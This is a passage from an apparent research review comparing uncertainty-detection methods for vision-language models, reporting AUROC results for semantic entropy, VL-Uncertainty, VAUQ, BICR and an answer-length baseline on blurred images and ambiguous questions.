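- 150 clear items.
- 150 items with image uncertainty, where at least four annotators reported a low-quality photograph.
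- 150 items with text uncertainty, where at least three called the question invalid or subjective.
- 122 items with cross-modal uncertainty. In 113 of these, all five annotators found the question ambiguous, as when it could refer to several objects. In the other nine, all five said that the photograph didn't contain the answer.

AUROC here is the chance that an unclear item gets a higher score than a clear one. It does not take into account whether the model's answer is correct.

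| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: image | Text | Cross-modal | Gemma 4 12B: image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy, VL-Uncertainty's sampler | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| VAUQ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
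| BICR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| BICR without the ranking penalty | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

To isolate the effect of blur and rewording, Wang and colleagues also computed semantic entropy from five answers to the unchanged input, using VL-Uncertainty's sampling settings and entailment model. Across five models and three kinds of uncertainty, VL-Uncertainty was at most 0.01 ahead of this version and up to 0.08 behind. Ordinary semantic entropy, which used ten samples, token probabilities, a lower temperature and a different entailment model, did far better with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Together, these differences mattered much more than altering the input.

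BICR had the highest scores for image and text uncertainty with Qwen2.5-VL-7B but was close to chance on cross-modal uncertainty. Removing its ranking penalty lowered its scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, so much of its success doesn't depend on the penalty. Wang and colleagues trained their own copy of BICR on just 430 questions from CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. That copy transferred well to real photographs for two models but not for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it scored 0.53, 0.46 and 0.55. Training on the 20,000 GQA labels used in the original study might have given a different result.

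With Gemma 4 12B, P(true) scored 0.29 on image uncertainty, which is worse than guessing, probably because the model often refuses to answer questions about bad photographs. A refusal such as "The photo is too blurry to tell" is a true statement, so the model should assign it a high probability of being true. When the researchers asked for a short phrase, which made refusals less common, P(true) rose to 0.79. The low score is therefore weak evidence about how well P(true) finds wrong answers.

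### When answer length does the detecting

Refusals also affect the other scores. A model asked to read a blurred label may explain at length why it can't, but simply answer "tomato soup" when the photograph is sharp. Wang and colleagues therefore tried ranking items only by the number of words in the answer. On some models, this baseline detected bad photographs better than semantic entropy did.

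The next table covers image uncertainty. Its last column gives the best of four sampling-based scores after the researchers controlled for length.

| Model | Refusals on bad photographs | Answer length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
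| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

They controlled for answer length in two ways. First, they compared clear and unclear items only when their answers had the same number of words. Second, they estimated how a score changed with length on clear items and subtracted that trend from every score. They kept the lower of the two AUROCs and tested whether it was reliably above 0.60.

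The scores failed this test for bad photographs on Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They passed for unclear questions on all nine models, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85. Cross-modal results ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, and only some passed. So the scores detect something besides length, but on some models they may add little beyond length when the photograph is bad.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers measured it and prompted the models. They cut answers to 20 tokens, and using full answer lengths raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's result from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking Gemma 4 12B for a short phrase reversed its ranking on bad photographs, where the best score was 0.88 and length alone scored 0.82. A refusal is also informative, though a user can recognize one without a detector.

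### Errors that no study has used to compare the methods

Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing probes and perturbation methods on the same wrong answers. They used 462 CLEVR questions, whose correct answers follow from the known contents of each scene, and damaged the image or question to find answers that changed from right to wrong. When they turned a fifth of the pixels black or white, 41% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about attributes changed in this way.

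Across seven models, they ranked these new errors against answers that stayed right. Semantic entropy had a median AUROC of 0.72, and the probability of the whole answer, which needs no extra samples, had 0.71 on the models that provide it. A score's final value was more informative than its rise after the damage, with median AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.60 over all the scores.

Wang and colleagues also tested VL-Uncertainty and BICR on such errors in a separate run, but they report only how strongly a rise in each score correlated with a new error. For damaged images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median correlations were weak, at 0.06 for VL-Uncertainty and 0.14 for BICR. These correlations don't show which method better separates right from wrong answers to ordinary questions.

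Seifi and colleagues' answers would suit a direct comparison, but they did not test probes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested probes but left out semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty. Neither team reports how well answer length alone detects errors. GPT-4o labelled Seifi and colleagues' answers without seeing the images, so it could have missed invented details. A direct comparison would need longer answers with labels for unsupported content, but BICR's own test includes only 60 open-ended questions.
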